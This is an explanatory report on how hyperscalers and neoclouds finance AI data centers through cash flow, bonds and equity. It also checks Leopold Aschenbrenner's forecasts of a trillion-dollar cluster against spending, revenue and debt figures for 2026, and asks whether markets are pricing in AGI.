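# Financing AI Infrastructure at Hundreds of Billions of Dollars, and Whether Markets Expect AGI

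## What AI infrastructure costs and the terms of its financing

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers, specialized chips, and power and network equipment that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The largest builders are five American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. They build for their own products, and most also rent computing to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most advanced models. Newer companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, also rent out computing, but they finance their business mostly with borrowed money. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, was about $150 billion in 2023 and will come to nearly $800 billion in 2026. Their operations do not bring in enough cash to cover that comfortably,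 so outside investors have to supply part of it.

Investors can finance this spending without expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A pension fund that buys an Alphabet bond needs Alphabet to repay it, and the advertising business may be reason enough to expect that. The statement that markets follow a path to AGI can therefore mean either that investors supply the money to build it or that bond and share prices reflect a belief that it is coming.

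Economists also use the term transformative AI for AI that has a large and lasting effect on living standards, through much faster growth or through existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The term is defined by effects rather than abilities, so an AGI that businesses adopted slowly might take a long time to become transformative.

### What a gigawatt contains and costs

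Engineers size an AI data center by its electrical power, because power limits how many chips can run at once. A large site draws hundreds of megawatts, and the biggest draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Fortune (2026) describes buildings of up to millions of square feet on hundreds or even thousands of acres. The chips, called GPUs, cost $25,000 to $40,000 each. Their racks are so heavy that builders set them on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors common in older cloud data centers. Cooling towers chill the water that carries the heat away, and fiber-optic cable links the machines.

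Epoch AI, a research group that tracks frontier data centers through satellite images and permits, puts their typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion pays for mechanical and electrical equipment, the building, construction labor and land. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads, so the same site's cost per gigawatt can be almost 50% higher when only server power is counted.

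In a newer estimate, Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles AI servers, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the site would hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. The racks would therefore cost about $32 billion, a little over two-thirds of the total, which is the same proportion as in Epoch AI's estimate. Of the other costs, the broker Bernstein estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that generators and turbines take about 6% of total spending, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%.

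Computing hardware becomes outdated sooner than the buildings and power equipment around it. Newer chips do the same work for less money and electricity, so a server can lose most of its commercial value within a few years even though it still runs well. A building shell or substation can remain useful for decades if the next generation of racks fits, but the raised floors of cloud-era data centers show that newer racks may not fit.

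Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site puts servers and the facility on the same scale by converting each capital cost into a yearly cost. It does this with a capital recovery factor, the fixed annual payment that repays one dollar, with interest, over the asset's life. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Epoch AI calculates a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, so $1 billion of servers costs its owner $240 million a year, while a $1 billion facility costs $130 million a year.

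The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year in this model, including running costs. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. An owner who plans for seven years but has to replace the hardware after three has understated the yearly cost by almost half. Electricity is a much smaller expense, at roughly $0.6 billion a year using Epoch AI's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity, 14% extra for overheads). Foxconn estimates $1.3 billion for electricity, but it also puts hardware depreciation at about six times that, or nearly $8 billion a year, a rate that would write off the racks in a little over four years.

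### Capital expenditure from 2023 to 2027

The asset manager Vanguard publishes a yearly series, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The table sets it against US gross domestic product (GDP).

| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth on the year before | Ratio to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% | 1.4% |
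| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% | 2.3% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | about 40% | about 3% |

The 2026 ratio uses a projection in Longterm Wiki that equates $700 billion with about 2.1% of that year's GDP. The other ratios are approximate, and the one for 2027 assumes that GDP grows by about 5% in current dollars. None of the ratios measures a contribution to US output, because the companies also build abroad and import much of their hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* counts only investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking, which it puts at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier share of 0.7%.

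Totals for the same year differ partly because companies define capital expenditure differently. According to Epoch AI, Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments for property and equipment. Microsoft also includes finance leases, which are long rental contracts that work much like buying on credit, when they begin. Meta instead adds the repayments on such leases. Epoch AI used regulatory filings to recalculate every company's spending as cash payments plus new finance leases, and got a 2025 total of close to $500 billion for the five hyperscalers, well above Vanguard's $416 billion.

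The companies' own guidance is the best check on spending for 2026. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) collects it as of November: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, an estimated $170 billion to $190 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027. Spending by other builders is no longer negligible. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), from the German investment site Aktiencheck, puts planned investment for 2026 at about $86 billion for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now has an AI business. It gives $38 billion for the neocloud CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius, another neocloud.

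Spending forecasts have risen through the year. In July the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $750 billion in 2026 (CNA, 2026). In October a Barclays banker told Vossos (2026) to expect around $1 trillion in 2027. In the newest estimate, from December, the rating agency Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion in 2026 and possibly over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Key4biz also reports that the six companies generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June.

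Some forecasts for 2027 are much higher. The research firm TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, but that total covers nine companies, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The wider list explains only part of the gap, because TrendForce also expects growth of 60%, compared with the roughly 40% implied by Vanguard's consensus.

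Recent experience favors the higher growth rates, at least weakly. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extrapolated the trend since 2023 to $770 billion for 2026, while companies and analysts expected slower growth. Spending then roughly matched the trend. However, some of the increase bought no extra capacity. Meta attributed one of its upward revisions in 2026 to higher component prices.

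### Debt, equity and the price of a bond

A company that needs outside money can borrow it (debt) or sell part of itself (equity, or shares). Lenders receive fixed payments and have first claim on the company's assets if it fails. Shareholders receive no fixed payments and are paid last, but they own a part of whatever profit remains. Very large AI profits would therefore enrich shareholders, while lenders would get at most their money back with the agreed interest.

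A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Suppose a company sells a ten-year bond for $1,000 and promises to pay $60 a year and return the $1,000 at the end. The buyer's yield, the annual return from holding the bond to the end, is 6%, close to the 5.97% average that Vossos gives for US corporate bonds in October 2026. If a ten-year government bond yields 5%, the company's spread, the extra yield over the government bond, is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. The spread compensates investors mainly for the chance that the company defaults, and for holding something harder to sell than government debt.

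Now suppose that investors come to demand 7%. The company still owes the same $60 a year, so the price has to adjust. At a yield y the bond is worth

60/(1 + y) + 60/(1 + y)² + … + 1,060/(1 + y)¹⁰

which at 7% comes to about $930. The holder has lost $70 on paper. The company pays nothing more on this bond, but its next one will have to offer $70 a year for every $1,000.

The price alone does not show why investors wanted 7%. They may have grown more worried about the company, in which case the government yield stayed at 5% and the spread doubled to 200 basis points. Or the government yield may have risen to 6%, because of inflation, public borrowing or an expectation of faster growth, while the spread stayed at 100 basis points. Doubts about AI borrowers would widen spreads, whereas any belief in transformative AI among bond investors should raise government yields.

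Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers by the likelihood of default. Debt rated above a certain threshold is called investment grade, and debt below it is called high yield or junk. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no high-yield debt. The hyperscalers are rated investment grade, but many neoclouds and data-center developers are not.

The real interest rate is the return in purchasing power. If a government bond yields 5% and investors expect prices to rise by 2.5% a year, the real rate is about 2.5%. In the United States, the yields on inflation-linked Treasury bonds, known as TIPS, show real rates directly. Economists compare real rates with a neutral rate, written r* and pronounced "r-star", which is the real short-term rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows. Central bankers have begun to connect AI with r*. The *Annual Economic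 Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, contains a box on transformative AI, long-term growth and r-star.

### How much AI-related debt there is

The most widely cited total comes from the US Federal Reserve, which found that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This debt made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

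Other totals for 2026 are lower, some by more than half. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) lists several of them, and CNA published a Reuters count based on data from LSEG, the London exchange group.

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | over $680 billion by October | Public offerings and Rule 144A sales for advanced computing, by any kind of borrower |
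| Market estimate in EconoTimes | $599 billion | "AI-related" debt, without a stated definition |
| Investment-grade estimate in EconoTimes | about $368 billion | AI-related bonds from investment-grade borrowers only |
| Five-company estimate in EconoTimes | $228 billion to $296 billion | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Reuters count in CNA | about $194 billion by July 7 | Bonds of the same companies without Microsoft |

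The estimates differ mostly in whose debt they count. The hyperscalers' own bonds make up well under half of the Fed's figure. Adding other investment-grade borrowers brings the total to about $368 billion, and high-yield borrowers and project companies account for much of the rest. This is consistent with the Fed's text, which attributes most of the debt to investment-grade technology firms, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

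The Fed's figure includes unregistered securities sold under Rule 144A, which large institutions can trade among themselves. It leaves out placements under Section 4(a)(2) of US securities law, in which a company sells debt privately to a few buyers. Direct loans from private funds and insurers are also hard to observe. The figure is therefore incomplete, but it is the widest count whose scope is clear.

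Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers' debt issuance to equal about a third of their capital spending in 2026. The broader total of $680 billion in debt is almost 90% of the year's $777 billion of capital expenditure, but that ratio is not the share of the buildout paid for with debt, because the $680 billion includes many borrowers whose spending is not in the $777 billion.

These are all amounts issued within a year. The Fed estimates that outstanding debt for advanced computing, including debt issued earlier, exceeds $1.1 trillion, again excluding private credit. In a November speech that Lichtenberg also reports, Fed governor Michael Barr said the seven largest AI firms, which include the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, should owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year. Barr's figure includes all debt on those firms' balance sheets, whatever it was used for, but excludes debt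 owed by neoclouds and project companies. Neither figure includes off-balance-sheet obligations, such as guarantees and leases that have not yet begun, which exceed $3 trillion at the same seven firms before discounting.

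## The argument that capital would follow a visible path to AGI

The best-known version of this argument appeared in June 2024, when the hyperscalers still paid for most of their construction from their own cash. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) devoted a chapter to the "trillion-dollar cluster", a group of linked computers costing more than $1 trillion that could train a single AI model by about 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. He was also an AI investor (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), so he stood to gain if others came to share his view.

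Aschenbrenner's figures extended past trends. The computing used to train the most advanced models had been growing about threefold a year. He valued the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 at roughly $500 million. If the trend continued, training clusters would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions in 2028 and over $1 trillion in 2030. The 2030 cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He expected total AI investment, which also includes the chips that serve customers, to roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

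Investors can finance the buildout in stages. A company builds a cluster, sells access to the resulting model, and uses the revenue to justify a cluster ten times as large. The path is visible in that investors can see earlier steps pay off while they decide about later ones. The argument assumes that more computing gives more capable models, that capability brings revenue, that revenue justifies very large borrowing, that capital markets can lend that much, and that industry can supply the chips and power.

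### From computing to revenue

Models have improved about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 2026. When Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, a leading model scored 60% on a graduate-level science test, and he predicted that models would master the test within a generation or two. By May 2026, the best score was 94.3%.

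Larger clusters may not be the cause of better scores. Dubach notes that many recent gains came from reinforcement learning after the initial training, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 on a fraction of its American rivals' budgets. If better methods can replace hardware, whoever pays for the biggest cluster may get little for the money. Aschenbrenner had partly answered this. He counted more efficient methods as a separate source of progress, worth about as much each year as extra hardware. The two multiply, so a company with better methods still gains by running them on more chips. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing. This seems to explain well why demand for chips kept rising, but it gives an investor no way to tell how much of a model's improvement came from hardware.

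Aschenbrenner raises the main objection on revenue himself, in a footnote to the essay that calls the time businesses take to adopt new technology a big uncertainty. Companies have usually needed years to reorganize their work around a new general-purpose technology, and models short of AGI might take a lot of work to integrate. He replies that later models would be more like a new colleague, whom a company can hire without changing its procedures. In that case, revenue might come late but then rise suddenly.

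Anthropic's sales look somewhat like that. They were running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026), which attributes much of the later growth to the coding tool Claude Code and the workplace product Cowork. By October 31, 2026, the rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites the company's filing. But programmers probably adopt new software more readily than most workers, so coding revenue is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

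### From revenue to borrowing

Revenue justifies a loan if it exceeds the yearly cost of what the loan bought. By Epoch AI's capital recovery factors, each dollar invested in a site has to earn about 20 cents a year, not counting the cost of electricity and staff. At that rate, the hyperscalers' $777 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 would have to bring in almost $160 billion a year, from AI or from their other services. Aschenbrenner argued that every tenfold increase in investment had so far paid for itself. After building the $500 million GPT-4 cluster, for instance, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly took in billions of dollars a year.

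The difficulty is that companies order clusters years before the clusters earn anything, so they commit to the next one before they know whether the last one was profitable. They also depend on a few customers who themselves need investors' money. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Microsoft's shares fell 12% after the company disclosed that 45% of its future cloud growth depended on OpenAI. Oracle, which had also built for OpenAI's demand, had nearly $250 billion of lease commitments on data centers with life spans of 15 to 20 years. Anthropic, as a customer, also relies on growth. According to its filing, it expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, an average of over $100 billion a year, which is more than its current revenue.

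One reply is that Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in ten months, so commitments that assume further growth are not obviously reckless. Another is that some builders could repay their debts even if AI disappointed. In the quarter to September, Microsoft had $18.6 billion of cash left after its capital spending and repaid $4.85 billion of debt, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. This second reply is convincing for Microsoft but much less so for Oracle, whose leases last far longer than anyone can reliably forecast OpenAI's revenue.

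Aschenbrenner relied mainly on historical comparisons to argue that capital markets were deep enough to fund the path to AGI. Investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3% of US GDP. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, Britain's railway boom was larger relative to its economy, and the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during the Second World War.

War borrowing is a poor guide to how much companies can borrow, because a government can tax its citizens to repay. A company has to persuade lenders, many of whom limit how much of any single borrower's debt they hold. When Amazon sold about $37 billion of dollar bonds in March 2026, investors placed roughly $123 billion of orders, according to Newsmax's *Amazon Leads Bond Sale Rush With $50B Offering* (2026). Investors often order more than they want, knowing that they will receive less, and even if Amazon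 had accepted every order, the sale would have fallen well short of the "many-hundred-billion dollar" one that Aschenbrenner foresaw. By July, orders for hyperscalers' bonds had fallen from nearly five times the amount on sale to below two times, according to CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026).

But borrowers do not need to raise everything in one sale. Alphabet raised almost $32 billion in under 24 hours in February by selling bonds in dollars, sterling and Swiss francs, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve's count for all borrowers had passed $680 billion for the year by October. Lenders have so far responded to the supply by asking for higher yields, and the technology companies have paid them. Vossos reports that in the decade to 2025 companies usually sold fewer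 bonds when borrowing costs rose, but that sales and costs rose together in 2026. Markets could therefore absorb that year's borrowing at higher yields, but this is little evidence of whether they could finance the $2 trillion of annual investment that Aschenbrenner projected for 2028.

### Power and chips

Aschenbrenner thought electricity would limit the buildout more than chips or investors' willingness to spend. He proposed using natural gas to generate it. The gas fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough to generate almost 150 gigawatts, and he calculated that 1,200 new wells could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, and the more efficient type would take about two years to build.

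The two-year estimate has proved too optimistic. Dubach reports that waiting times for the largest gas turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027. A large turbine ordered in 2026 might arrive in 2032, too late for a cluster planned for 2030. Aschenbrenner was right that companies would turn to gas despite their climate pledges. Meta ordered ten gas plants for its planned Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and developers across the United States have proposed more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity, though many of those proposals may never get turbines.

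Chips looked easier to him, because AI used less than a tenth of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips. AI could grow for several years by taking capacity from other products. But he projected that AI would need all of that capacity by about 2028 and four times as much by 2030. This would require dozens of new factories at around $20 billion each, and he worried that TSMC might not try to build them. He also expected shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, but thought suppliers could expand both fairly quickly. If supply cannot keep up, extra capital raises prices instead of capacity, as Meta's component costs already suggest.

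### The forecasts by late 2026

| Forecast in the essay | Position by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue reaches a rate of about $10 billion a year by early 2025 | OpenAI reported this rate in June 2025 | Missed by a few months |
| A large technology company's AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at $50 billion in October | Missed |
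| World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | $777 billion of capital expenditure at five hyperscalers, not all for AI | Met |
| AI investment above $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Forecast of about $1.1 trillion for the same five companies | Open, on course |
| A single corporate bond sale of several hundred billion dollars, once AI revenue passes $100 billion | Amazon sold about $54 billion in March | Open |

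The investment forecast also holds up when only AI spending is counted. Epoch AI estimated that spending at an annual rate of around $450 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and spending rose after that.

The revenue forecast failed partly because of its arithmetic. Aschenbrenner started from OpenAI's rate of $2 billion a year in February 2024 and assumed that revenue would double every six months. That trend passes $80 billion around the end of October 2026 and reaches $100 billion in December, about half a year later than he wrote. Anthropic's $81 billion was therefore almost exactly on the trend, although he had based it on OpenAI's sales and was thinking of established companies such as Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure as $50 billion, well below the trend. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop,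 2026) reports that Azure took in $33.2 billion in the September quarter, or over $130 billion at an annual rate. But Azure includes ordinary cloud services, so the figure does not meet the forecast.

Aschenbrenner expected the giant bond sale only after the revenue milestone, so its absence does not yet count against him. Amazon's $54 billion, a figure from CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026), combines a dollar sale with a euro sale the next day. As of that week, the largest single bond issue was still Verizon's $49 billion sale in 2013, according to Sabah's *ABD’de kurumsal tahvil satışlarında günlük rekor kırıldı* (2026). Aschenbrenner also thought the first $10 trillion company might soon follow the revenue milestone. In November the most valuable listed company was Apple, at $5.1 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81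 billion in largest IPO ever*.

Investment thus came earlier than the essay predicted, and revenue came somewhat later. The essay predicted that $100 billion of AI revenue would persuade large technology companies to "go all out", but they raised their spending to this level before AI revenue reached that figure. They may have been confident about where AI was heading. They also had large profits from advertising, software and retail to spend and to borrow against.

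### Supplying money and pricing in AGI

Aschenbrenner did not think investors already believed in AGI. He ended "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of the online *Situational Awareness*, by hinting to buyers of shares such as Nvidia's and TSMC's that the buildout was "still not even close to fully priced in". Dubach quotes him as saying elsewhere that investors might make a hundred times their original stake if markets priced in AGI. In advising investors, Aschenbrenner therefore assumed that money could flow into AI for years without prices reflecting what he thought was coming.

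Alphabet's borrowing shows how this can happen. Its February bond sale included a 100-year sterling bond that yielded 1.2 percentage points more than ten-year UK government bonds. Investors ordered almost ten times the £1 billion on offer. Bloomberg notes that pension funds and insurers favor long-dated debt. It suits them because they owe pensions and annuities decades from now. The bond pays the same interest whether or not anyone builds AGI.

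Suppose a share in a rich technology company will be worth $300 if AGI arrives and $80 if it does not. An investor who puts the chance of AGI at 10% values the share at $102 (0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 80), while one who puts it at 30% values it at $146. The company's bond pays $106 in both cases. At a given interest rate, both investors value the bond equally, so we cannot infer from a purchase how likely the buyer thinks AGI is. Someone who expected AI to speed up growth dramatically might even avoid a 100-year bond, because faster growth would raise interest rates and lower the bond's price.

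Mohit Mittal of the bond manager PIMCO described the same asymmetry in Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026). He thinks a lot has to go right for hyperscalers' shares to return more than 7% a year for ten years, but their lenders would do badly only if a lot went wrong. The example works less well for a neocloud, which has no advertising business to fall back on. Its lenders need demand for AI computing to last, though that requires far less than AGI.

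Share prices are more sensitive to beliefs about AGI, but some shareholders also supply money without holding such beliefs. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November from its stock market listing and a private placement. Index funds, which have to buy whatever enters their index, will purchase up to 30% of the shares offered in the listing by the end of the year, according to an estimate by the research firm Intropic reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors who could choose whether to buy changed their valuations within weeks. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October, but $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. Expectations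 about AGI are unlikely to have changed that much in a month.

### A path to AGI and a path to profit

Investors can also be very optimistic about AI, and pay high prices for it, without expecting AGI. Aschenbrenner himself assumes "powerful but pre-AGI systems" in his revenue milestone. He illustrates it with Microsoft Office, which had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI assistant, Microsoft would collect $140 billion a year, and the price would be worthwhile if the assistant saved each worker just a few hours a month. An investor who expected only this could finance the same data centers as one who expected AGI.

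The two expectations justify the same spending only up to a point. At 20 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar invested, the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner projected for 2026 would have to earn about $100 billion a year, which the Office example would cover. His $2 trillion for 2028 would have to earn about $400 billion a year, roughly what Microsoft would collect if every Office subscriber paid. The $8 trillion for 2030 would have to earn about $1.6 trillion a year, on top of what earlier investments have to earn. An investor interested only in office software would have stopped well before then. Aschenbrenner justifies this larger investment by the tens of trillions of dollars that white-collar workers earn worldwide each year, some of which would go to AI companies if their systems could do the work. He adds that a government might finance the project for national security if private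 returns were not enough.

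## Cash flow and corporate bonds

Until recently, hyperscalers other than Oracle could pay for nearly all their data centers with cash from their existing businesses. Operating cash flow is what customers pay a company minus what it spends on staff, suppliers, taxes and other running costs. Free cash flow is what remains of that after capital expenditure, and a company can use it to pay dividends, buy back shares, repay debt or buy stakes in other companies. If free cash flow is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

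### Cash from operations and what it has to cover

Amazon's cash flow after capital expenditure went from a surplus to a shortfall in less than two years. In 2024 its operations brought in $115.9 billion, of which $38.2 billion was left after capital expenditure. Amazon reported that the remainder fell to $11.2 billion in 2025, and according to Fortune (2026) it fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. For the year to September, Amazon (2026) reported a shortfall of $42.4 billion. Operating cash flow was 45% higher than in 2024, but capital expenditure was about 170% higher.

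Profits barely reflect such a shortfall, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years the company expects to use it. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit. The purchases exceeded the operating profit of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube.

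| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure relative to operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | 125% |
| Alphabet, year to September 2026 | $179.5 billion | $159.8 billion | $19.7 billion | 89% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 121% |
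| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 106% |

Alphabet's third quarter looks somewhat worse than its underlying business because the company paid a $5.2 billion European fine dating from 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and built up a stock of AI chips to sell. Free cash flow would have been negative even without the fine. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that it was also negative in the previous quarter, for the first time in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company.

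Payments to shareholders come on top of capital expenditure. Meta (2026) paid $1.4 billion of dividends in a quarter when it had no free cash flow. Alphabet stopped buying back its shares and sold $12.4 billion of new ones. Amazon pays no dividend, but it planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, an amount that is not deducted when calculating free cash flow.

The five hyperscalers' combined operating cash flow roughly equals their capital expenditure. In July, Goldman Sachs forecast $750 billion of capital expenditure and about $778 billion of operating cash flow, according to CNA. Goldman also expected $250 billion of new debt, which would leave the companies almost $280 billion for dividends, buybacks, debt repayments, stakes in other companies and savings. Capital expenditure for the year has since risen to $777 billion, so if Goldman was right about cash flow, almost nothing would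 be left over before borrowing.

However, the five companies cannot pool their cash. Microsoft still has cash left after capital spending, while Oracle was already burning cash in late 2025 and planned to burn tens of billions of dollars more over the next several years, according to Mint.

Some of the borrowing is a choice. Alphabet ended September with $265.1 billion of cash and securities, enough to cover a $9.1 billion quarterly shortfall for about seven years, but it still sold $28.7 billion of bonds that quarter. One likely reason is that its spending is about to rise. Its 2026 plan requires it to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year, and it expects a significant increase in 2027. A fund manager told CNA that spending of $300 billion in 2027 could scare the market. If Alphabet spent that much each year and its operating cash flow didn't grow, its savings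 would last a little over two years. Those savings are also part of why lenders charge Alphabet so little.

Amazon justifies spending more than it takes in by saying that customers are waiting. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that chief executive Andy Jassy expects the cloud business to grow by 40% in each of the next two years, after 39.3% in the latest quarter. If he is right, a company that built only what its cash flow allowed would lose those sales to a rival. Amazon has also recovered from a shortfall before. Its free cash flow was −$23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and was positive again by 2024. But hyperscalers' spending fell slightly in 2023, and forecasts for 2027 don't include a similar fall.

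### Amazon's March 2026 sale, from announcement to pricing

A company that wants to borrow tens of billions of dollars hires banks, called bookrunners, to collect orders from investors. The company usually offers several bonds of different lengths, known as tranches, because a life insurer may want to lend for decades and a corporate treasurer for only two years.

War in the Middle East pushed up oil prices by 30% and closed the US market for new bonds on Monday, March 9, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Markets steadied overnight, and at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning in New York, Amazon announced bond sales in dollars and euros. JPMorgan coordinated both sales, and 26 other banks took part.

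The dollar sale had 11 tranches, maturing in two to 50 years. The banks first indicated a total of $25 billion to $30 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* (2026). Newsmax reports that in early discussions the spread on the 50-year bond was about 155 basis points over US government bonds. Orders for all the tranches reached about $126 billion. That demand allowed the banks to cut the 50-year spread to 130 basis points and raise the total to $37 billion. For every $1 billion of 50-year bonds, the lower spread saves Amazon $2.5 million a year, or $125 million over 50 years.

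Investors placed $126 billion of orders for $37 billion of bonds, a cover ratio of 3.4. MUFG's *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026) lists the order book as the largest of all time. The ratio was still below the year-to-date average of 4.1 for US investment-grade sales because the sale was so large.

Order books shrink once investors see the final spread and some decide the bond is no longer worth buying. Orders for Amazon's $15 billion sale in November 2025 fell by more than 40%, from about $80 billion to $47 billion, compared with a more usual fall of around 20%, according to The Business Times' *AI bubble and growth fears are creeping into US credit markets* (2025). A cover ratio therefore depends on whether it uses peak or final orders. Analysts have compared the ratio of 3.4 for Amazon's March sale with 1.6 for its next dollar sale, in July. But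 the March ratio uses the $126 billion that CNA's *Amazon targeting $37 billion in bond sale amid AI push* (2026) describes as peak demand, while the July ratio uses final orders. The July ratio was about 2.5 at peak orders, so demand did weaken, though probably by less than the usual comparison suggests.

Buyers also received a concession: the new bonds yielded slightly more than Amazon's existing bonds of similar maturity. Without it, investors could just as well have bought the existing bonds. Newsmax calls the concession in March modest. CNA puts the median concession on hyperscalers' bond sales at 12 basis points in 2026, up from 2.25 in 2025. On $37 billion, 12 basis points would add about $44 million a year to a borrower's interest.

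The euro sale followed on Wednesday because the joint announcement came too late in the European day to price it on Tuesday. Amazon had never borrowed in euros. It aimed to sell at least €10 billion of bonds and sold €14.5 billion. IFR puts combined orders for the dollar and euro bonds at $158 billion, which implies that orders for the euro bonds were only about twice the amount sold.

The banks earned $84.7 million on the dollar bonds, or about 0.23% of the money raised. Amazon's total debt rose to $122 billion, from $58 billion at the end of October. That was still small relative to its market value of $2.3 trillion, but Amazon paid more to borrow than the average investment-grade company. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s Mega Bond Sale Is Cheap* (2026) attributes this to the large amount of such debt, since investors worry about having too much money in one sector if AI revenue disappoints.

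### From $28 billion a year to $279 billion

The five hyperscalers sold an average of $28 billion of US bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $121 billion in 2025, according to Bank of America figures in CNA (2026). LSEG's count for 2025, which excludes Microsoft, is $108 billion. Hyperscalers had raised $279 billion in 2026 by December 2, according to LSEG figures in CNA, or about 36% of their capital expenditure.

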